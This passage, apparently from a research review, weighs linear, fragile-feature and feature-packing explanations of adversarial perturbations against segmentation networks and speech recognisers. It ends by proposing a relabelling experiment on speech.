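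Universal perturbations fit the linear account well, because in a linear model the best perturbation is the same for every input. The formula that Stevinson and colleagues derive for their small networks doesn't depend on the input either. For segmentation, though, the strongest evidence supports fragile features. Metzen and colleagues' network produced much the same target scene from the perturbation alone, as if the attack had found patterns that the network labels "building" or "road" in any picture. Some of those patterns must be specific to that network, since the attack didn't produce the scene on PSPNet.

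Feature packing explains segmentation less well than the table suggests. A Cityscapes network has only 19 classes, so its last layer usually has more than enough dimensions to represent them separately. The interference would have to come from earlier layers, where there is the least evidence for it.

Repeating the relabelling experiment on speech would be a more direct test. Researchers could alter recordings so that one recogniser transcribes them as randomly chosen phrases, train a new recogniser on the altered recordings with those phrases as the transcripts, and then test it on ordinary speech. If it did better than chance, fragile features would explain at least some of the attacks on speech. A failure would be harder to interpret, because whole sentences might be too hard to learn from such faint patterns.
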